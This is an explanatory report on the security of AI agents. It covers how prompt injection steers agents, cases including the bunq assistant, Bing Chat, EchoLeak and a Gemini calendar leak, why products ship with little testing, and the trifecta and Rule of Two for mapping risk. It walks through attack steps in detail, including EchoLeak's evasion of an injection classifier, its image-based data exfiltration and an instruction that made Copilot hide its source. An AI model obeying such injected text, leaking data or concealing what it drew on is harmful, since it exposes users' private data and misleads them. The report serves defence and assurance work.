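# Security risks of AI products that act on their own: prompt injection, inadequate testing and how to assure them

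## How products hand decisions to a language model, and how attackers exploit it

A large language model (or "model") is a program trained on text that continues whatever text it receives. In the simplest products, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. Many companies now sell products in which software acts on the output directly, so if the model writes a refund request, the software pays it. Engineers call such a product an agent. An agent runs a model in a loop with tools, which are functions the model can call to do things like send an email, query a database or run a command. The result of each action goes back to the model, which then produces its next output. When CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents in May with its counterparts in four allied countries, it described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical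 environments.

Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write it to steer the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model act against the wishes of the developer or the user. The attacker doesn't need a password or a bug in the surrounding code, and often only needs to be able to send a message.

### One email through an invented assistant

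A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service assistant. The assistant reads email sent to the shop's support address, looks up orders, issues refunds and replies to customers, using a separate tool for each job. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, gives the order number and asks for a refund.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides an agent's work into six steps, and handling the kettle email involves all of them. The agent receives its prompts, which are the developer's instructions (the refund policy and a description of each tool) and the task of handling the next message. It may then retrieve reference documents, such as the shop's returns page. Ordinary software combines all this with the customer's email in the context window, which is all the text the model sees at one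 step. The model may write some reasoning about what to do. It then writes a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters, for example to look up the customer's order number.

The model cannot access the database directly. The surrounding program extracts the tool call from the model's output, runs the query with the shop's credentials and adds the order record to the context window. The program then runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model writes a call to the refund tool, and the program issues the refund and receives a confirmation. On the next pass, the model writes a reply to the customer and the program sends it.

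A different sender could add a sentence below his complaint that is addressed to the assistant rather than the staff and worded like one of the shop's own instructions. It might ask for a refund he is not owed, or for another customer's address. The sentence enters the context window with the rest of his email, in the same stretch of text as the refund policy. If the model follows it, the model produces a well-formed tool call, which the program executes like any other. The sender does not have to break in, because the credentials are valid and the database works as designed.

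A real bank's product had much the same weakness. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their security firm, Blue41, on the assistant in the app of the digital bank bunq. The attacker only had to transfer €0.02 to the target with hostile text in the description field. When the account holder later asked for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant retrieved that text too, which let the attacker deliver a personalised phishing message through the conversation. The attack was possible because a stranger could write into a field that the bank's software later passed to the model. This is the firm's own account of work for a client, and it describes a proof of concept, not a theft.

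### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Developers label the parts of the context window with special markers, which show where the developer's instructions end, where the user's request begins and which text came back from a tool. Model makers also train their models to give the developer's text more authority than a web page or an email. But the markers are part of the text too. In their survey, Wang and colleagues contrast this with conventional programs, which have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent holds trusted prompts, partly trusted reference documents and untrusted tool results in one memory, and they attribute prompt injection to the lack of privilege isolation between these inputs.

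Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels count inside the model. They put identical passages of web text under the labels for five roles, including developer, user and tool output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the classifier to text whose style and label conflicted. When text sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output, the classifier gave a probability of 79 to 88 percent, on three of the models tested, that the text belonged to the user. If those models had gone by the labels, the probability would have been near zero.

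In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The researchers could measure the confusion before the model had written anything. The method needs access to a model's internal activations, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models, so for those the explanation remains an inference. The explanation does account for something developers see in practice. A model can resist a hostile sentence because it recognizes that the sentence came from an email, or because the sentence resembles attacks from its training. As Ye and colleagues point out, only the first protects against wording that nobody has tried before.

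A developer of the hypothetical assistant can put every email between markers and warn the model not to obey anything inside them. This probably makes the model less likely to follow a hostile sentence, but it doesn't rule that out. A security engineer used to databases would expect a fix that makes it impossible.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use SQL to query databases. In a carelessly written web application, the programmer builds a query by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks in an SQL command. A visitor can then type characters that close the quotation and start a new command, which the database will run. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) gives the example of a username that deletes the whole table of users. The standard remedy is the parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the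 visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, whatever characters it contains.

Simon Willison, a software developer, hoped at the time that models would get a similar arrangement, with one parameter for the instructions and others for named blocks of data. One OpenAI model already took the instruction and the input in separate fields, but attacks through the input field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post saying that such "parameterized prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current language model architecture.

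*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the fullest account of where the comparison fails. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database engine carries out instructions but only stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query can enforce this distinction because the engine already makes it. A language model has no such built-in distinction, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but both methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C worries that many security professionals with web experience equate prompt injection with SQL injection, and may therefore trust a mitigation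 to do what a parameterised query does.

David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. In the invented shop, the deputy is the assistant, which may issue refunds, and the person tricking it is a stranger with an email account. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a model "inherently confusable". He concludes that a developer can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but should not plan on removing the risk. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

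This argument rests on how models work and isn't a proof, so he says only that there is "a good chance" that a proper mitigation never comes. It also can't establish how often attacks succeed against a given product, which has to be measured. He keeps only the historical part of the SQL comparison. Programmers built SQL into a great many websites before they dealt with injection, and better defaults arrived only after a decade of compromises and leaks. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

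### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

An attacker carries out direct prompt injection by addressing the product himself, and indirect prompt injection by writing something that the product will read for someone else. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line of text in his CV, which a recruiter's software then passes to a model for scoring. The hostile email to the invented assistant is also indirect, because the assistant reads the mail on the shop's behalf. If the shop also put the assistant behind a chat window on its website, typing the same sentence there would be direct injection. Wang and colleagues counted 17 papers on direct attacks and 20 on indirect ones in the literature up to October 2025. Most of the agent-specific work was on indirect attacks. They treat tampering with training data or reference documents as another route of attack.

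Direct and indirect injections also differ in whom they harm. The author of a direct injection usually turns the product against the company that runs it, whereas an indirect injection can turn it against a user who only asked about his transactions.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant this. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application and is possible only if the application joins trusted text with untrusted text. In the invented shop, a model that reliably refuses to discuss weapons could still pay a refund to the wrong person, because asking for a refund is innocent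 in itself.

However, sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the vendor Pillar Security, notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the text impersonates a role with more authority. A buyer told that a product has "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask which attacks the seller means.

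### How the problem became public

The first known report of prompt injection was private. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that Preamble, an American AI safety startup, wrote to OpenAI about the weakness on 3 May 2022 and that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble published the report on 22 September, after its researchers had described the weakness in an academic paper. Willison, who is often credited with the name, attributes it to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who on 13 May 2022 asked whether services built on GPT-3 could suffer an equivalent of SQL injection and called it a prompt-injection attack.

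Few people noticed until September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an order to write something else. The model followed that order, even when the request warned at length that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison published the post that put the name "prompt injection" into general use. A report from the same month in the AI Incident Database describes a Twitter bot run by the job site Remoteli.io, which used GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. Users found that they could make it repeat ridiculous phrases, hundreds joined in, and the bot shut down. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

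These were direct attacks, and the damage was mostly embarrassment. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect attacks and tested them on products in use. The main target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page's code that the browser does not display, and the model followed them. In one session it tried to get the user to reveal his real name and then urged him to click a link. The injected text had given it only the goal, not a method. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they came from the page, and in most cases the injected instructions affected the rest of the conversation.

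The paper's other results were weaker. Hostile text in a software package could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggested to programmers, but the effect depended heavily on context and fell sharply in larger applications. In the demonstration closest to the invented assistant, a model read an incoming email, looked in the address book and sent the hostile text on to others. The researchers ran it on a mock-up they had built themselves, with prepared content and no connection to real systems. The paper also does not report how often its attacks succeed. It established in 2023 that a stranger could steer a widely used chat product without talking to it. At that point, it was still a forecast, though a well-founded one, that the same could happen to a product that can read email and issue refunds.

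### Why an action is worse than a wrong answer

When a model gives a wrong answer, a person may notice the error or not act on it. A tool call, however, takes effect as soon as the program executes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the agency's concern that agents can act faster than people can review what they do. David C's rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the invented shop, that means assuming that anyone who knows the support address can directly use the refund tool and the order database.

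Some actions are also hard to take back. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, says banks consider customers responsible for purchases their AI agents make, because the customers authorised the agents to act. In his example, the agent buys the wrong thing without any attacker being involved. The invented assistant could likewise misread an honest complaint and refund the wrong order.

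## Why these products ship without adequate security testing

A shop like the hypothetical one would probably build its assistant on a platform rented from a software company, which would in turn rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Before switching on the refund tool, someone at the shop might ask whether anybody had tried to attack the assistant through its email. For most agents on the market, the answer is not in the public documents.

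### What the makers of agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, records what the makers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers chose the 30 from 95 candidates, which they found with the help of language models. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside itself and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. The last requirement excludes a single-purpose assistant like the shop's, but the index includes platforms on which a shop could build one, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze.

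Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, using websites, documentation, papers and demos. A second person reviewed every entry. The researchers ran no attacks of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23 percent responded, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the index's *Further Details* page, the makers of only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Business platforms, the kind our shop would rent, did worst overall. The researchers found nothing for 66 percent of the platforms' safety entries, compared with 44 percent for chat products.

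An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. A company may test thoroughly and keep the results to itself, perhaps because they would help attackers, or it may show them to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. So we can't tell from the Index how many of the 25 went untested, but it does show that a buyer who relies on public documents usually can't distinguish a tested product from an untested one.

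### What open code and surveys add

Open-source projects allow a more direct check, because their developers usually publish the tests along with the code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found ordinary software tests in 87.3 percent of the projects and security or safety tests in 60.5 percent. Only eight projects, or 5.1 percent, had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

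One of the projects, browser-use, lets a model operate a web browser. Its developers test that the agent cannot open a prohibited site and that the software removes password fields before the model sees a page, but by the reviewers' criteria they have no test for a page that tries to steer the model. Of the 152 projects that offered several routes to the same capability, 142 had some form of approval or authorization control. Developers rarely checked, however, whether such controls still work when the model reads hostile text.

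These counts cover only what is visible in the code repository, and the sample leans towards coding and browser agents. The researchers also used a language model to help find relevant files and did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. Even if they missed half of the projects with injection tests, the true share would be only about 10 percent.

Customers could in principle do the testing that makers leave out. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64 percent of the organisations surveyed had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Of all the organisations surveyed, 40 percent review their tools periodically and 24 percent assess them once.

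The improvement is probably real but hard to measure. This edition had 804 qualified respondents, up from 321 in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), so part of the rise may come from a different mix of organisations. Respondents also described their own employers, and a "process" could be anything from a serious attack exercise to a questionnaire for the vendor.

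Official British figures look much worse. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31 percent of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that only 24 percent of those had security measures to manage the risks. Another third of the group had no plans for any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The group includes firms that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to secure, which lowers the figure. The British survey also counts very small businesses, whereas most of the World Economic Forum's respondents were security chiefs and other executives. Our shop is more like the British sample.

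### Testing the model instead of the product

The best-documented cause is that much published testing covers only the model. The large developers publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model and what they found. Staufer and colleagues found that these mostly deal with dangers such as catastrophic misuse, and that few evaluations test the whole agent. The model's developer can't learn from testing the model alone whether the shop's assistant pays refunds to strangers, because the developer doesn't know that the refund tool exists.

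Responsibility for the finished product is also split. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the case studies in the Index, lets a business create an agent by filling in templates. HubSpot supplies the platform and chooses the model, which comes from OpenAI. The business decides what the agent does and whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model, so the business becomes responsible for protections specific to its agent. A business with no security engineers may not realise this.

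The split between model makers and product makers is well documented, but its effect on testing is an inference. All four agents with published evaluations of their own come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make both the model and the product. This supports the inference, but these companies are also rich and closely watched, which might explain the result just as well. Making both is clearly not enough, since Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that develops its own models, had public information for only one of the eight safety fields.

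### Why testing is hard to do and quick to expire

The 20 teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), all with agents in use or in pilots, said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. They expected to get security from the design, for example by giving the agent read-only access. That is sensible for an agent that writes fault reports for an engineer, but an assistant meant to issue refunds can't do its job with read-only access. The paper also surveyed the builders of 86 systems in use or in pilots, and 69 percent of those systems retrieved confidential data, which even a read-only agent could leak.

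These teams also struggled to test for ordinary correctness. Three quarters of them had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and relied on user feedback and comparing versions in live use. Some had spent months collecting and labelling examples. Others had customers whose tools differed so much that one set of tests would not work for all of them. The interviews are direct evidence of what developers prioritise, but the researchers recruited heavily through their own professional networks, and teams with embarrassing products had little reason to take part.

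Agents are also harder to test because their outputs vary. Programmers are used to tests that give the same result every time unless the code changes. An agent can refuse a hostile email on one run and follow its instructions on the next, because the software usually picks the model's words partly at random. Suppose a certain email has a 1 percent chance of succeeding against the invented assistant on each try, and each try is independent. A tester who sends it 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures. She would need about 300 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and those tries would cover only one wording of one attack.

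None of these studies showed that companies test less because of this arithmetic, but Pan and colleagues found that it affects design. Teams said they limit how many steps an agent takes before a person steps in, partly because the model's planning is unpredictable, and 68 percent of the surveyed systems ran for at most ten steps. Such a limit can reduce the damage from a strange decision, but a ten-step limit would still let the assistant pay a refund, which takes only two or three.

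Even a thorough test goes out of date when a company replaces the model. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and evaluations to particular models, and newer models could break a working agent, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones. Those breakages concerned quality, but security results probably go out of date too, because a model's resistance to injection depends on its training, and a new model has been trained differently. A company that wants current results has to pay for its attack tests again at every upgrade. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different providers, which multiplies the combinations to test.

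### Who pays for a missing test

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market where only the sellers know the cars' faults. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000, a bad one is worth $5,000, and half the cars are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most about $7,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market.

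Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this kind of reasoning to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). For agents, the argument would start with two platforms, one that spends heavily on attack tests and charges more to cover the cost, and one that spends nothing on them. The shop sees similar demonstrations and similar pages about trust and safety from both, so it buys the cheaper one. The careful company then has a reason to cut its testing budget, or at least not to increase it.

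The facts in the Index fit the lemons account. Makers had documented some compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents but disclosed internal safety results for only five. Corporate purchasing departments are used to asking for compliance certificates, so one would expect roughly this pattern if makers publish what helps them sell. But no study cited here observed buyers choosing between a tested agent and a cheaper untested one, so the account remains an inference.

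There is also some evidence that buyers care about risk. ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* describes a survey by the research firm Ponemon in which only 38 percent of respondents said their organisations had fully or partly adopted agents. ASIS lists concern about risk among the reasons for delayed deployment, and 43 percent of respondents said they lacked the proper controls. This caution slows the whole market, but it rewards companies that test their products only if buyers can tell which companies those are.

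Anderson gave equal weight to who bears the loss. When customers disputed cash-machine withdrawals in the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong, while in Britain the customer had to show that the bank was wrong. He argued that British banks became careless because they had less reason to be careful. If the invented assistant pays a false refund, the shop loses the money. If it reveals an address, the loss falls on a customer who never chose the assistant and may not know it exists. The platform's maker was in the best position to test the assistant, but it loses nothing directly in either case unless a contract or a court makes it pay.

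These products can clearly harm outsiders, given how they work. It is again an inference that companies test less as a result, and there are exceptions. The attack on bunq's assistant would have harmed account holders, yet the bank worked with a security firm to find and fix the weakness. A bank has a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to, which may be much less true of a small software vendor.

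Competition is the first explanation people usually give, but it has the least evidence behind it. Anderson argues that in markets where customers attract more customers, the company that gains a large base early tends to win, so it makes commercial sense to ship now and fix problems later. The World Economic Forum says that the drive to adopt new AI features "often outpaces security readiness", but this is a general remark in its report, not a survey result. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, getting agents to work reliably at all came ahead of security. Fear of a rival might explain why a team releases an agent before it works reliably, but confirming this would require asking the teams.

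### The argument for releasing early

Developers can reasonably reply that a laboratory test covers only what the testers thought of, while real customers write odd emails, attach strange files and ask for things nobody planned for. On this view, a company learns more from a month of limited release than from another month of internal tests. The argument has some historical support, since Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection against Bing Chat when the public was already using it.

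*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes something close to a trial of this idea. Researchers ran agents with email and a shared chat server in a live laboratory environment for two weeks. They invited everyone in the laboratory and interested collaborators to use the agents and try to break them. They chose this open format to find faults that nobody had thought to look for. The participants found at least ten significant security breaches.

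The trial supports half of the argument, that inventive people testing a running system find faults quickly. But the researchers used invited testers and exposed no paying customers. A company could run the same kind of trial before release, with dummy accounts and play money. The researchers also did not run a conventional test on the same agents, so nobody knows how many of the ten breaches it would have missed.

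Just over half of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed serve the company's own employees. The teams they interviewed said that they release internally first because errors do less harm there and people are at hand to catch them. This works well for honest mistakes but less well for prompt injection, because restricting who may use an agent doesn't restrict who can write to it. If a shop let only three employees use an assistant that reads customer email and pays refunds, anyone could still send it an email. To reduce the risk of injection, the shop would also have to restrict who can email the assistant, or have it draft refunds without paying them.

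Early release is also better suited to finding mistakes than attacks, unless someone is paid to attack the product. Customers complain when they get the wrong refund, but a thief who gets a refund he isn't owed won't report it, and the payment looks like any other in the records. A new product may also have too few users to interest attackers, so a first month without reported attacks is weak evidence that it will resist them later.

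People who find a weakness also need somewhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that only 64 percent had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that 18 percent explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. A company that releases a product early to learn about its problems will miss many of them if it has no such channel.

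### What an outsider can look for

Buyers and journalists can't see a company's internal tests, but they can often make a good guess at whether they exist. They can start by checking whether the safety document covers the product or only the model inside it. A report on the product should include which tools the agent had during the tests and whether the testers put hostile text into the emails, web pages or files it read. If the shop's vendor sends only the underlying model's system card, the shop learns nothing about the refund tool. The vendor may still have private results, which the shop can ask to see under a confidentiality agreement. A refusal would be stronger evidence that the tests don't exist than a lack of published results.

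Certificates can mislead in a similar way. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common standards, concern how a company manages information security in general, so a vendor that cites them in reply to a question about prompt injection has not answered it. Buyers also need details about any penetration test. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had carried out a penetration test on Breeze, but not the method or the results. A buyer would want to know whether the testers attacked the agent through the content it reads or only attacked the website around it.

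If the vendor has changed the model since the test, the result applies to an older product. A claim that the agent "passed" is weak unless the vendor says how many attempts the testers made. Some platforms, including Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer their protections as optional modules, so the buyer should ask for results with the settings it will use.

Anyone who can read code can check whether an open-source agent has a test that feeds it hostile text and fails if the agent acts on it. Dai and colleagues recommend a stricter test, which fails when someone removes the safeguard. Without such a test, a developer could accidentally disable the approval step and still see every test pass.

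A buyer's quickest check is to read the company's policy on vulnerability reports. In the 264-vendor study, many makers of AI applications had a generic policy that did not address AI security. If the policy doesn't mention prompt injection, the buyer can ask whether the company accepts reports of it, and has reason to be wary if nobody there understands the question.

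## Mapping what the product can read, do and send

Testers of the invented shop's assistant first need to know what an attacker could reach through it. The first step is therefore to list every source the model reads and who can write to it, every tool and the credentials behind it, and every path by which data can leave. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, advises security teams to review prompts, retrieval and the screens that display a model's output, as well as the interfaces they already review.

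### Three lists

For the invented assistant, a first attempt at the list of sources might be "customer email, order database, returns page". Customers typed some of the order database's contents, such as their names and delivery notes, so it is not safe just because it belongs to the shop. The attack on bunq's assistant came through such a field in the bank's own transaction records. The list therefore needs a separate entry for every field that an outsider can fill in.

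Each entry should also describe what the model receives, which can differ from what an employee sees. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through a "skill", a file of instructions that users install to teach an agent a task. The attacker added invisible characters to a legitimate skill about security practices, from a source the user had good reason to trust. A user who opened the file would have seen nothing odd, but the model read the characters as an order to run a command.

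For each tool, the second list records which parameters the model fills in, which account the tool runs under and what that account is allowed to do. It matters, for example, whether the model chooses who receives a reply or the program always uses the sender's address, and whether the refund tool will pay out more than the price of the order.

The third list, of what the product can send, is the hardest to complete. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways a tool could leak data "almost limitless". A tool can leak data if it can make a web request, even just to load an image, or if it can give the user a link to click.

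### The confused deputy

The second list includes credentials because of the confused-deputy problem that David C described. A stranger who writes to the invented shop is entitled to hear only about his own order, but the lookup tool runs under an account that can read every order. If his email leads the model to request another customer's record, the database returns it because it checks only whether the shop's account has permission.

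*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares the model in an attack like EchoLeak to a "suid" program on a Unix computer. A suid program runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, so a user who can manipulate it gains access they don't otherwise have. Engineers try to keep such programs small and check their input strictly, but a model's input is free text, which is much harder to check.

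OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent acts. The inventory therefore needs two entries for each tool, one for what its account may do and one for what the person behind the request is entitled to. The invented lookup tool's account can read every customer's order, but the customer making a request is entitled to see only their own.

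### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb help pick out dangerous combinations from the lists. Each names three properties of an agent. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed in October and drew on his rule and a similar policy for the Chromium browser.

| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
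| What it reads | "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| What it can reach | "Access to your private data" | B: it has "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| What it can do | "The ability to externally communicate", in a way that could let someone steal the data | C: it can "change state or communicate externally" |

Willison advises users to avoid combining all three of his properties. A single tool can have all three, as GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did. MCP is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The server could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

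Meta allows an agent at most two of the three properties within a session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window. If an agent needs all three in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The rules differ most on harm other than data theft. Suppose the invented assistant could pay refunds but could not send messages. It would then lack the third part of the trifecta, yet a stranger could still get money out of it. Paying a refund changes state, so that ability counts under Meta's rule.

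Meta's rule is harder to satisfy than it looks. Meta suggests that an example email bot could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two would make the invented assistant useless. Restricting the recipients doesn't help either, because the assistant has to reply to the stranger who wrote in. That leaves human approval, but Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, objects that approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires.

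The diagram that accompanies the rule also goes further than Meta's text. The version described on Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every overlap of two properties "Safe", whereas Meta claims only that the rule avoids "the highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts public replies in the shop's name, with no access to private data, has only two of the properties. A stranger could still get it to post a fraudulent link for customers to click. Counting properties within a session also misses instructions that an agent saves to memory in one session and reads back in another.

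Neither rule covers an attack that only changes the assistant's answer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, hostile text in an invoice makes an assistant report a total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. The attack leaks no private data and changes no records, but a person may act on the wrong number. Meta acknowledges that its rule isn't sufficient against misinformation in an agent's response.

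Both rules also assume that an injection can succeed. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three properties, but this is no longer true of every model. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a test in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets from his assistant by email. About 6,000 attempts failed against the assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules against obeying emails. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through. The rules are best used to find out what a successful attack could reach, because they don't measure how likely one is.

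### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to an outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim built an attack that extracted data from it with a single email, even though outsiders can't query Copilot and it couldn't send email on its own at the time. They named the attack EchoLeak, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. The account below follows the report by Ravia, who heads the team that discovered the flaw, and the case study by Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

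The email first had to pass a Microsoft classifier meant to detect prompt injections. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot searches the mailbox for text related to the employee's question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each. The attack required the employee to ask Copilot a question that matched one of these topics. Aim calls it "zero-click" because she did not have to open the email or click on anything.

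The context window now held the hostile email, the employee's conversation and any internal documents Copilot had retrieved. In the email, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context window and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A server can log every address browsers request from it, so a single request would deliver the secret. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company led the model to use data from inside it.

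The researchers still had to get the address out of Copilot. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing links in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. The employee would have had to click such a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image, which a browser fetches automatically. The browser blocked the request because Microsoft allowed Copilot's page to load images only from approved domains.

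The list included Microsoft's own services. The researchers found one in SharePoint that would fetch an outside address only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request to the attacker's server with the secret in the address. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it in the answer.

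According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft deployed the fix in May 2025. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral also say that Copilot began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. The copy on exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw as "fully mitigated", rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists "Exploited" as "No".

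Aim knew of no affected customers either, and Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that its customers were unaffected, but the advisory doesn't explain how Microsoft checked. Victims probably wouldn't have reported an attack, because they would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

A list of Copilot's tools would not have revealed this path, because the data left through the window that displayed the answer. Microsoft knew the window was a risk and had added two safeguards. But its list of approved domains did not account for services on those domains that could forward requests elsewhere.

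Varonis, another security firm, has since found two more leaks in Copilot, both using crafted web addresses. The OECD's incident monitor covers them in AI-generated summaries, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) and *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), which report that Microsoft patched both.

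### A calendar entry as the way out

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant that attackers could exploit without a web request to their own server. According to The Hacker News, which quotes Miggo's report, an attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether she had any meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then read her calendar, including the invitation, and followed the instructions. It summarised her private meetings for a particular day, put the summary in the description of a new event, and gave her a harmless answer.

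Miggo says that many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. Google has since fixed the flaw. The article mentions no real thefts and gives no success rate, so it shows only that the attack was possible.

Meta's rule works better than the trifecta for the Gemini case. Creating a calendar event changes state, so it counts under Meta's rule whether or not the person drawing the map knows who can see the calendar. Someone applying the trifecta could easily have classed it as an internal action, because the data never left Google Calendar. However, Meta's rule also covers many harmless actions. Praetorian, a security firm quoted in the same article, similarly treats any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to as a potential way out for data.

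### A map of the invented assistant

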